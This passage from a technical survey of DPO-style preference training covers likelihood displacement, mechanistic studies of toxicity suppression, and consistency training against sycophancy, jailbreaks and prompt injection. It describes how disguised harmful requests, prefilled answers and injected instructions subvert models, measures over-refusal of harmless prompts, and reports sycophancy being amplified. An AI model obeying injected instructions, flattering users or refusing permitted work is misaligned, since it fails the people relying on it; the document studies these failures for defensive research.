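Im and colleagues also examined which tokens in an answer lose probability, comparing each token's probability before and after training three models on UltraFeedback for one epoch. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 after DPO, but in a typical answer the token that fell most lost about 10, which is enough to make the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, 4.9% of tokens lost more than 2, and the reported figures imply that these tokens account for about two thirds of the net fall. On OLMo-7B-SFT, 1.8% of tokens account for a similar share. Many of these tokens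 are word fragments, punctuation marks and line breaks. A model can therefore improve while its preferred training answers become very unlikely, because the drop may come mostly from a few details of their wording.

The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the average change on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks in brackets.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
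|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% (−2.8) | 21.7% (−3.3) | 9.0% (−1.6) |
| N-DPO | 25.5% (−1.0) | 25.0% (+3.0) | 9.9% (+0.7) |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% (+0.8) | 15.9% (+1.4) | 4.4% (+1.3) |
| DPO with an SFT term | 20.1% (+3.9) | 4.1% (+0.5) | 2.7% (−4.9) |

N-DPO beats DPO on both measures for all three models. Part of the gain comes from averaging over tokens. When both versions averaged over tokens, the penalty added 0.7 to 1.9 points to the win rate.

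The evidence that the penalty reduces displacement is weaker and comes mainly from Llama, where the preferred answers kept roughly their original probability throughout training. On Mistral, the average drop in log-probability among the worst-affected tokens grew from 4.1 to 6.0. On OLMo, it shrank from 5.9 to 4.5, but more tokens were affected and the average drop over all tokens more than doubled. The N-DPO runs also used learning rates about three times as high as the DPO runs, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

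### Loss, ranking and generation

Developers usually watch the loss during DPO, and sometimes how often the margin is positive. Neither shows whether the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, or how often it will produce the preferred answer. Five policies from the example, where 73% of labels favour "good", illustrate this.

| Policy | "good" | "bad" | "other" | Average loss | "good" above "bad"? |
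|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.69 | No |
| Early in training | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.67 | No |
| Displaced | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Separately trained logits | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.58 | Yes |
| RLHF optimum | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.58 | Yes |

From the first row to the second, the loss falls but the ranking stays wrong. From the second to the third, the loss and the ranking both improve, but the probability of generating "good" drops from 25% to 5%. The accuracy measure that Wills and colleagues analyse depends only on whether the margin is positive, so every policy after the first gets a perfect score.

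Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often real models rank pairs correctly. Most of the preference-trained models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, were right on fewer than 60% of pairs in common datasets. On one dataset, Zephyr ranked 42% of pairs correctly, whereas with perfect optimisation it would have ranked about 99% correctly at the median β they considered. Length explains some of the shortfall, because preferred answers tend to be longer. After correcting for length, Zephyr's accuracy was 54%, still close to guessing.

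They also derived the loss at which a ranking becomes correct. If $c$ is the log of the dispreferred answer's reference probability divided by the preferred answer's, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when the loss on that pair is at most

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.41 and the loss only has to fall from 0.69 to 0.60. If the reference model makes the dispreferred answer 20 times as likely, as in the earlier example with a log-ratio of −3, the loss must fall to 0.20. The average loss over many pairs can be low even when the losses on such pairs are still above their thresholds.

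Chen and colleagues followed 1,000 training pairs from HH-RLHF while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in loss came from widening the margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

Better ranking accuracy did not reliably lead to better answers either. Early in training, Pythia 2.8B's ranking accuracy and win rate (judged by GPT-4 on 500 prompts) rose together. After the weights had moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving.

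SimPO, a variant of DPO, drops the reference model and uses an answer's average log-probability per token as its reward. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) write in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that this makes the ranking in training agree with the ranking in generation, whereas the two often disagree under DPO. The rankings are guaranteed to agree only when the answers have equal length. A 50-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 has a higher SimPO reward than a 10-token answer with token probabilities of 0.8, but it is about 20 times less likely. SimPO also compares only two answers at a time, so it leaves their total probability as unconstrained as DPO does.

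### What happens to a penalised behaviour inside the network

DPO can make a behaviour rare without removing the parts of the network that produce it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed this for toxic language in GPT-2 medium. They ran DPO on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences, and the average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

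The researchers had already identified neurons that promote toxic words. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines how strongly a given internal state activates it, and a value vector, which the neuron adds to that state in proportion to its activation. DPO barely changed these vectors or any of the model's other weights. The toxic neurons became less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the internal state away from the region that activates them. To test this explanation, the researchers multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model's general prediction quality did not get worse.

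Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models and found the explanation incomplete. Setting only the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels reproduced just 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the internal state away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, with a modest net reduction. The study corrects the earlier account of where the change occurs, but the value vectors were again nearly unchanged, which supports the view that DPO redirects the computation and leaves the toxic material in place.

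We would expect this kind of shift from the geometry of a DPO step. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates DPO's effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's internal state. The approximation is best for comparing two candidate next tokens. For whole answers, it applies only at the point where they first differ, and it cannot capture behaviour that depends on context.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of pairs with a different objective, REPO, which aims to remove the internal features themselves. REPO trains a small auxiliary network to classify, from the internal vectors, whether a token belongs to a toxic or a harmless continuation, and trains the language model to make the two indistinguishable. A second term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original. On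 GPT-2 small, REPO reduced toxicity to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO. Toxic behaviour was also harder to restore afterwards through further fine-tuning or attacks on the prompt. The tests used models of at most 2 billion parameters, so it is still unknown whether erasure works as well in large models.

### Using DPO to suppress a behaviour

A developer who wants to suppress a behaviour cares about its total probability across all the ways of expressing it, but a preference pair contains only one of them. Suppose that "bad" is one wording of a harmful reply and that other wordings make up 60% of "other". The reference model then gives a harmful reply 60% of the time, with 30 percentage points from "bad" and 30 from "other". If displacement moves the policy to 0.05 for "good", 0.01 for "bad" and 0.94 for "other" without changing the mix within "other", the recorded wording almost disappears,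 but the total is still 57%. At the RLHF optimum it would be 26%. N-DPO would not solve this, because its penalty favours keeping the probability of "other" unchanged.

The most direct check is to sample answers before and after training and count the harmful ones. Logging the preferred answers' log-probabilities takes almost no extra compute and is an early way to detect displacement, although a fall may be benign if it comes from a few punctuation marks.

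The choice of pairs probably matters more than the choice of penalty. In the refusal experiment, DPO caused displacement when the pairs were near-identical refusals, but not when they were drawn from a varied set of models and labelled by people. A pair should therefore contrast the behaviour with its absence, and the data should include several wordings of the behaviour as dispreferred answers. Comparing the preferred answer with the model's current most frequent answer also helps, because the loss then includes part of "other".

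Even a large reduction in the behaviour has been measured only on the prompts in the test. If DPO works by shifting internal states away from a region that still exists, a prompt that shifts them back could revive the behaviour. The toxicity studies revived it by editing weights and activations, so they do not establish that a typo or an irrelevant sentence would be enough. Only safety tests on altered prompts can establish that.

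## Training with DPO pairs built from perturbed prompts

DPO on clean prompts does not control what a model does on altered ones, so the natural next step is to add altered prompts to the training data. The DPO baseline of Irpan and colleagues does this without changing the loss. If $y_w$ is the model's answer to the clean prompt $x$ (preferred) and $y_l$ its answer to the perturbed prompt $\bar{x}$ (dispreferred), the margin is

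$$m_\theta=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid\bar{x})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid\bar{x})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid\bar{x})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid\bar{x})}$$

Both answers share the prompt $\bar{x}$, so the normalising constant cancels, as in standard DPO. Developers use the clean prompt only to obtain $y_w$, so it does not appear in the loss. Building the pairs does not require anyone to write or label answers.

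### A sycophantic answer, worked through

Suppose the model usually answers the train question correctly with 40, but usually says 54 when the user suggests 54. The first two columns of numbers give the reference model's probabilities, and the last two give the optimal policy's probabilities for the prompt with the suggestion.

| Answer | Clean prompt | Prompt suggesting 54 | DPO optimum, β = 1 | DPO optimum, β = 0.5 |
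|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 54 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 45 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

If developers record one answer per prompt, they will most likely get 40 from the clean prompt and 54 from the perturbed one. The label then never varies, and no finite margin minimises the loss. The optima in the table apply when developers sample many answers to each prompt. In that case, a pair has 40 as the chosen answer and 54 as the rejected one with probability 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, and the reverse with probability 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, so the odds are 32 to 1. These odds equal the odds of 40 against 54 on the clean prompt (16 to 1) divided by the odds on the perturbed one (1 to 2).

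The same calculation works for every pair of answers. The labels therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the reward of an answer is the log of its clean probability divided by its perturbed probability. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid\bar{x})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid\bar{x})\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid\bar{x})}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

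At β = 1, the optimum on the perturbed prompt exactly matches the model's behaviour on the clean one. A smaller β overshoots. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the optimum would give 40 a probability above 0.99, although the model gives it only 0.80 on the clean prompt. The overshoot helps here because the suggestion suppressed the right answer more than any other. If the suggestion had suppressed 45 the most, a small β would have made 45 the dominant answer.

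### When the answers agree, or the clean one is wrong

If the model answers 40 to both the original and the perturbed prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are identical, so the margin and its gradient are zero whatever the policy does. The model learns nothing from the pair, even if it had only a 30% chance of answering 40 to the perturbed prompt. Pairs whose answers agree in substance but differ in wording are worse, because DPO then trains the model to prefer one correct wording over another, and such near-identical pairs can cause likelihood displacement. Developers should filter out both kinds of pair.

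If the model answers the clean prompt incorrectly and the perturbed prompt correctly, the DPO pair labels the wrong answer as preferred. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training can make a model consistently unsafe. For harmful requests, they kept only the prompts that the model refused when the request was plain and answered when it was disguised.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, gave models different kinds of misbehaviour and then trained them to be consistent across prompts. The training suppressed some brittle faults, such as exploiting flaws in a reward, but amplified sycophancy. They recommend removing sycophancy by other means first and retesting the model for safety afterwards. The faults were artificial, so the size of the effect in ordinary models is uncertain. The mechanism is plausible, though, because if a model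 also flatters users on clean prompts, its answers to those prompts are bad training targets.

### Imitating the clean answer or the clean activations

Irpan and colleagues compared two methods that use no dispreferred answer with a DPO baseline. One is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced earlier. BCT is ordinary supervised training that minimises $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid\bar{x})$ to raise the probability of the clean answer after the perturbed prompt.

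Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the network's internal state before it writes anything. Each layer of the network updates a vector for every token, and ACT pulls these vectors on the perturbed prompt towards the ones that the original model computes on the clean prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\bar{x})-h_{\mathrm{ref},t,l}(x)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

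Here $h_{t,l}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$. The two prompts have different lengths, so the average covers only their shared ending.

The idea came from an experiment that involved no training. When the researchers copied the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B as it processed the perturbed prompt, the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. BCT works differently, since training Gemma 3 4B with it increased the distance between clean and perturbed activations.

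### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues trained five models on multiple-choice questions in which the user prefers a wrong option, and tested them on other questions, taken from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For each method they tried several learning rates and kept the run with the best balance of resistance and accuracy on validation data. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's preferred option, with its accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions in brackets.

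| Model | Before | DPO | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 (61.0) | 72.0 (60.9) | 61.7 (61.6) | 64.0 (58.6) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 (76.9) | 71.9 (77.2) | 80.0 (78.7) | 82.4 (77.7) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 (65.9) | 66.1 (65.3) | 74.0 (66.0) | 73.3 (66.5) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 (81.4) | 72.5 (82.9) | 79.5 (82.3) | 80.1 (83.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 (90.3) | 73.0 (89.6) | 89.2 (89.1) | 86.7 (87.8) |

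DPO was by far the best method on the smallest model and the worst on the other four. DPO made Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic than it had been before training.

This may be because a model that already resists most suggestions usually gives acceptable answers to both prompts, so few of its pairs contrast a right answer with a sycophantic one. DPO's gains roughly follow this pattern. They were 23.1, 4.0, 4.7, 1.5 and −13.0 points, ordered from the model that resisted least before training to the one that resisted most. Five models are too few to confirm this explanation, and they also differ in family and size. BCT does not need the answers to differ, because every example raises the probability of the clean answer.

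MMLU accuracy also depended on the source of the preferred answers. Supervised training on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, lowered Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. BCT, which used Gemini's own clean answers, kept it at 89.1%.

### Results on harmful requests

A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, for instance as role-play, so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. The filter described above left 830 to 1,330 training examples per model, each with a refusal as the clean answer and a non-refusal as the perturbed answer. This table gives the percentage of disguised requests from the ClearHarm benchmark that succeeded. The brackets give the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered, using WildJailbreak requests that resemble harmful ones.

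| Model | Before | DPO | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 (95.2) | 2.2 (88.6) | 2.1 (92.2) | 16.9 (93.3) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 (93.3) | 1.8 (88.5) | 3.5 (90.5) | 13.5 (95.2) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 (98.1) | 20.8 (91.4) | 33.7 (92.4) | 72.4 (100.0) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 (97.1) | 5.6 (76.2) | 11.0 (89.4) | 56.3 (100.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 (98.1) | 3.5 (63.8) | 2.9 (73.1) | 52.2 (95.2) |

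DPO does much better here than on sycophancy, as we would expect if it needs pairs that contrast the behaviour with its absence. It clearly beat BCT on three models and roughly tied with it on the other two. On WildguardTest, a second set of disguised requests, the requests also succeeded less often with DPO than with BCT on three of the five models, including Gemini (8.1% against 8.4%).

DPO also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Every model in the table answered fewer of them after DPO than after BCT, though the evidence is thin because this set has only 105 prompts. On XSTest, a similar set of 86 prompts, DPO did worse than BCT on two models, better on two and the same on one. ACT barely changed how most models handled harmless requests, but many disguised harmful requests still succeeded. Training Gemini with BCT and ACT together gave about the same result as BCT alone.

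The researchers also tried negative preference optimisation, which uses only the dispreferred answer, but could not get it to work well despite much tuning. Lowering the probability of one harmful answer does not specify what the model should say instead.

### A follow-up on five models

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, repeated the comparison of BCT and ACT on two Gemma 3 models, two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B, but left out DPO. They measured how much more often a model picks a wrong option when the prompt suggests it. On held-out prompts, BCT left 78% of this effect on average, while ACT left 4%. A new variant that matches attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others, left 2%.

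BCT did much worse here than Irpan and colleagues found, and the gap is even wider on harmful requests. For Gemma 3 27B, the success rate on ClearHarm went from 49% to 51% after BCT, whereas in the earlier study it fell from 76.4% to 11.0%. The follow-up had only 164 suitable harmful requests for this model and trained a small set of added weights instead of the network's own attention weights. Either difference could have affected the result, so BCT's effectiveness seems to depend heavily on the training setup.

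ACT's near-perfect score on multiple-choice questions also did not carry over to a set of sycophancy questions from Anthropic, where 50% means no sycophancy. The average rate on these fell from 90% to 80% with ACT and to 78% with BCT.

BCT did best on failures that unfold over a whole response. One attack supplies the opening words of the model's answer so that the model will go on to comply. On the two models tested, BCT eliminated the extra compliance this caused, while ACT increased it.

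Training against one perturbation can also weaken a model against another. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers. This worked, but the success rate of disguised harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, even with requests it should refuse.

### Safety pairs across topics and attack styles

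In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) examined how much data DPO needs and how far its effect transfers. They collected 2,949 dangerous requests on 27 topics and disguised them in about 20 ways, which gave 61,830 prompts. The dispreferred answers were the model's own unsafe responses to these prompts. Two other models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small, wrote the preferred answers, which were safe responses to the undisguised requests. The test topics and attack styles did not occur in training.

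Attack success fell by 10% to 30% on the two harder of four benchmarks after training on 2,153 to 6,410 pairs. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in Qwen 2.5 7B, which kept improving steadily. The cost was about $3 for the small models and $20 for those with 70 billion parameters or more. Adding topics or attack styles helped less than adding pairs, and the most effective attack styles differed between models.

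Transfer to unseen styles is encouraging, but these were all fixed templates that the researchers collected in advance. The test averages over them, so it does not measure what an attacker could achieve by searching for a new one.

Over-refusal depended on the model and the amount of data. With close to 4,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 70B refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious. Llama 3.1 8B was stable with that many pairs, but with 50,000 it refused up to 35% of these prompts, and 70% of a harder selection. Qwen 2.5 72B stayed stable even with 100,000 pairs. The refusal count relied on keywords such as "I apologize", so it may include some answers that apologise and then help.

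Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing ordinary preference data into the training set because every mixture they tried made attacks more successful. But they measured only attack success in that experiment, and Irpan and colleagues expect such mixing to fix over-refusal. A developer who cares about both would need to measure both before deciding whether to mix in the data.

### Instructions hidden in data

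A language model that reads emails or web pages is exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in the text. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) defends against this with DPO pairs whose prompts contain injected instructions. For example, a user might ask for a recipe, and the data might contain the word "omelette" followed by an injected question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the dispreferred one explains the origins of yoga.

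The dispreferred answer here is a response to the injected question alone, not the model's response to the combined prompt. It therefore always differs in substance from the preferred answer, even when the model would have ignored the injection. This avoids the pairs with no substantive difference that probably hurt DPO on sycophancy, but it risks training against a response the model would never have given.

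SecAlign had a serious side effect at larger scale. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama 3.3 70B and tested the model on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks that require calling tools. Without any attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, that was often the user's real request, and the model returned an empty answer.

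Meta-SecAlign instead puts about half of the injections at the beginning and takes both answers from the model being trained. Each change mattered, as the table shows. The last column gives the injection success rate on SEP, a benchmark of instruction-following tasks.

| Author of the answers | Injection position | AgentDojo tasks completed | SEP injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 59.8% | 99.7% |
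| The model itself | End only | 15.5% | 4.0% |
| An old OpenAI model | Beginning or end | 15.5% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5 | Beginning or end | 57.7% | 36.2% |
| The model itself | Beginning or end | 84.5% | 4.0% |

GPT-5 is a far stronger model than Llama 3.3 70B, yet its answers made worse training data. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch in style, which training has to overcome before it can work on security. (The rise above 59.8% is peculiar to this model. On three others, the defence cost about 1 to 2 points.)

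### What the dispreferred answer adds

Imitation raises the probability of one good text. But even a likely long answer has a tiny probability, so almost all the probability remains on other texts, including bad ones. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that this is why defences based on imitation fail, and they compared SecAlign with one such defence, StruQ.

On Llama 7B, imitation lowered the average log-probability of the bad answer to about −140, and DPO lowered it to −300. This difference by itself is weak evidence of greater robustness, because a text with a log-probability of −140 already has a probability of about 10⁻⁶¹ and will never appear, while other wordings of the same bad answer might.

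The attack tests are better evidence. Automatically optimised injections succeeded 27% of the time against Mistral 7B Instruct with StruQ and 1% of the time with SecAlign. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the rates were 45% and 8%. The strength of the penalty on the bad answer also seems to matter. On Llama 7B, one kind of optimised attack succeeded 34% of the time against a method that penalises the bad answer only slightly, and 15% of the time against DPO.

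On SEP, StruQ, which trains by imitation, let through 0.1% of injections placed at the end of the data, compared with 6.5% for SecAlign. But StruQ had also stopped answering many legitimate requests. It scored 18.9% in a comparison where 50% means answers as good as the undefended model's, while SecAlign scored 46.6%.

DPO's own weakness is the reference model, which it evaluates on the perturbed prompt, where that model misbehaves. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, evaluate it on the clean prompt instead:

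$$m_{\mathrm{SecPO}}=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid\bar{x})}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid\bar{x})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

In the train example, the odds of answering 40 rather than 54 are 1 to 2 on the perturbed prompt and 16 to 1 on the clean one. With β at 0.5, a DPO margin of 1 corresponds to odds of 3.7 to 1, still far below those on the clean prompt. A SecPO margin of 0 corresponds to odds of 16 to 1, and a margin of 1 means 118 to 1. At the start of training, the SecPO margin is −1.73, so the pair's gradient weight is 0.85, compared with 0.5 under DPO. A pair that the perturbation does not affect keeps a weight of 0.5.

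The researchers' own analysis shows that the DPO and SecPO losses push each pair in the same direction and differ only in its weight, so their claim that DPO forces the model to retain insecure behaviour is overstated. When the label never varies, neither loss has a finite optimum, so switching losses changes which pairs training concentrates on and how far it gets before it stops. The practical effect was still large, as three adaptive attacks, which tailor the injection to the defended model, had success rates 2.4 to 4.6 times lower against SecPO than against DPO when both used the same training attacks.

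Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, got good results with no dispreferred answer at all. The model writes its own response to the perturbed prompt, and the original model then scores every token $z_t$ of that response as if it had seen the clean prompt:

$$A_t=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid\bar{x},z_{<t})$$

Here $z_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before $z_t$. Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely. Suppose a response gives the omelette recipe and then turns to yoga. A word of the recipe might have a probability of 0.8 under the trained model and 0.9 under the original, for a score of 0.12. The first word about yoga might have a probability of 0.5 under the trained model and 0.0001 under the original, for a score of −8.5.

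DPO handles such mixed responses badly because its preference labels apply to whole answers. Meta-SecAlign never trains on them. In the pairs used by Irpan and colleagues, a mixed response would be the dispreferred answer, so DPO would penalise the recipe part as well as the yoga part.

Peng and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B against an attacker model trained specifically to defeat each defence. The attack succeeded on 97.9% of examples without a defence, 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% with SecOPD. It succeeded on 61.2% when the defence was reinforcement learning that scored whole responses, so sampling fresh responses was probably not enough without the token scores. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD were nearly equal against a fixed attack on AgentDojo, which succeeded 5.5% and 4.7% of the time, respectively.

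StruQ trained the model to imitate fixed texts and never penalised what the model itself wrote, so its failure does not show that a defence needs a dispreferred answer. DPO adds a penalty for one recorded bad answer, while SecOPD penalises any bad tokens the current model produces, whatever the wording. DPO takes less compute than SecOPD because it needs no new responses during training, so it is a reasonable choice when the failure is easy to record and the two answers in each pair differ in little else.

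## Preferences between prompts and the missing normalising constant

SecAlign and the DPO baseline of Irpan and colleagues compare two answers to the same altered prompt. A preference between prompts instead compares two prompts for the same answer. For example, an annotator might judge that 40 is a better answer to the train question than to "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" Such judgements do not fit neatly into the DPO formula, because the normalising constant Z(x) cancels only when both prompt-answer pairs have the same prompt.

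### What the comparison requires

The Bradley-Terry model extends to prompts in the obvious way. For a fixed answer $y$, the chance of preferring prompt $x_1$ to prompt $x_2$ is

$$P(x_1\succ x_2\mid y)=\sigma\big(r(x_1,y)-r(x_2,y)\big)$$

Ordinary preference data do not determine this difference, because they do not fix the overall level of each prompt's rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to the train question would make that question preferred over almost any other prompt, whatever the answer. A preference between prompts therefore needs a reward scale that means the same thing for every prompt, such as how correct the answer is. On that scale, the train question and "What is 8 times 5?" should be equally preferred when the answer is 40.

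Putting DPO's expression for the reward into the difference gives

$$r(x_1,y)-r(x_2,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_2)}+\beta\log\frac{Z(x_1)}{Z(x_2)}$$

Let $x_1$ be the prompt from the earlier example, where "good", "bad" and "other" have rewards of 1, 0 and 0 and β is 0.5. Let $x_2$ be a prompt for which all three answers have a reward of 0. The optimal policy for $x_2$ is the reference model, so its log-ratios are 0 and $Z(x_2)$ is 1. When both prompts are answered with "good", the true reward gap is 1, which corresponds to a 73% chance of preferring $x_1$. The log-ratios give a gap of 0.59, or a 64% chance, and the missing constant accounts for the other 0.41. When both are answered with "bad", the true gap is 0 but the log-ratios give −0.41, so a formula without the constant wrongly predicts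 that people prefer $x_2$ 60% of the time.

β log Z(x) is the best possible score on the RLHF objective for prompt x, so leaving it out means assuming that both prompts have the same best possible score.

In the example, this assumption would distort training. If 73% of labels prefer $x_1$ for the answer "good", the loss without the constant is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1. Making "good" more likely after $x_1$ cannot produce this difference alone, because its probability would have to be 1.48. Even a probability of 1 gives an implicit reward of only 0.80. The remaining 0.20 has to come from making "good" about a third less likely after $x_2$, where the reference model was already optimal.

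### Methods that drop the constant

Much of the work on prompt contrasts concerns models that accept images. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 preference pairs about images. Removing all the images from the training data barely changed its score on MMHalBench, a test of how often models invent details. DPO had apparently taught the model which answers sounded better without making it use the images.

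Their method, mDPO, adds a term that compares the same answer after the original image $m$ and after a random crop $m'$:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m',x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m',x)}\right)$$

The image is part of the prompt here, so the two sides of the comparison have different normalising constants. Wang and colleagues include the constant when they introduce the reward but omit it from this loss without comment.

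mDPO also has an "anchor", a term that rewards keeping the preferred answer at least as likely as under the reference model. On MMHalBench, which has a maximum score of 6, DPO scored 2.28. The anchor alone raised this to 2.36, the image contrast alone raised it to 2.50, and the two together raised it to 2.96. The anchor may help so much because the image contrast can improve while the answer becomes less likely after both images, provided that it falls further after the crop.

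The choice of the rejected image also mattered. On another test, 44.3% of answers mentioned an object that was not in the image after DPO, 40.7% after mDPO with unrelated images, and 27.0% after mDPO with crops. On a third benchmark, the model's descriptions also covered fewer of the objects present after mDPO, 67.4% compared with 74.1% after DPO.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, change the prompt and the answer together. Their method compares each preferred answer in a training batch with the dispreferred answers to all the prompts in the batch. The score for prompts $i$ and $j$ is

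$$s_{ij}=\omega_{ij}\,\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,j}\mid x_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,j}\mid x_j)}\right)$$

where the weight $\omega_{ij}$ is larger when a separate text model rates the two prompts as similar in meaning. Yin and colleagues drop the constants openly. They argue that similar prompts have similar constants and that the weights suppress the remaining pairs, but they also list the assumption of a constant Z(x) as a limitation.

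Similar prompts can have quite different constants, though. On the train question, the reference model answers 40 with probability 0.80 without the user's suggestion of 54 and 0.30 with it. Suppose 40 has a reward of 1 on both versions and every other answer has a reward of 0. At β = 0.5, β log Z is then 0.91 for the clean version and 0.54 for the misleading one. The true reward gap for 40 is zero, but the optimal policy's log-ratios, scaled by β, would make 40 look better on the misleading version by 0.37. The constants differ because the reference model does worse on the misleading version, as it typically does on perturbed prompts.

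In tests with Mistral-7B on HH-RLHF, the win rate was 72.3% for DPO, 68.4% when all comparisons across prompts had equal weight, and 78.5% when the weights depended on similarity. Each figure comes from only 256 prompts, so its standard error is almost 3 points. The drop with equal weights is what we would expect if unrelated prompts make bad contrasts, since a dispreferred answer about cooking provides little information about how to answer a question on tax. The missing constants need not be the reason for the drop.

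### Crossed groups in which the constants cancel

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, wanted models to notice every constraint in a long instruction. They start with an instruction $x_1$ and a suitable answer $y_1$. Another model changes the constraints so that $y_1$ no longer complies, which gives $x_2$, and then writes a suitable answer $y_2$. The method compares the two matching combinations with the two mismatched ones. Write $a_{ij}$ for the implicit reward of answer $y_j$ after prompt $x_i$. The reward gap between the groups is then

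$$\begin{aligned}&r(x_1,y_1)+r(x_2,y_2)-r(x_1,y_2)-r(x_2,y_1)\\&\quad=a_{11}+a_{22}-a_{12}-a_{21}+\beta\log\frac{Z(x_1)\,Z(x_2)}{Z(x_1)\,Z(x_2)}\end{aligned}$$

Each prompt appears once in each group, so the last term is zero. With $y_1$ as "good" and $y_2$ as "bad" in the earlier example, the implicit rewards give 0.59 + 0 − (−0.41) − 0 = 1, which is the true gap.

The four terms can be grouped in two ways:

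$$(a_{11}-a_{12})+(a_{22}-a_{21})=(a_{11}-a_{21})+(a_{22}-a_{12})$$

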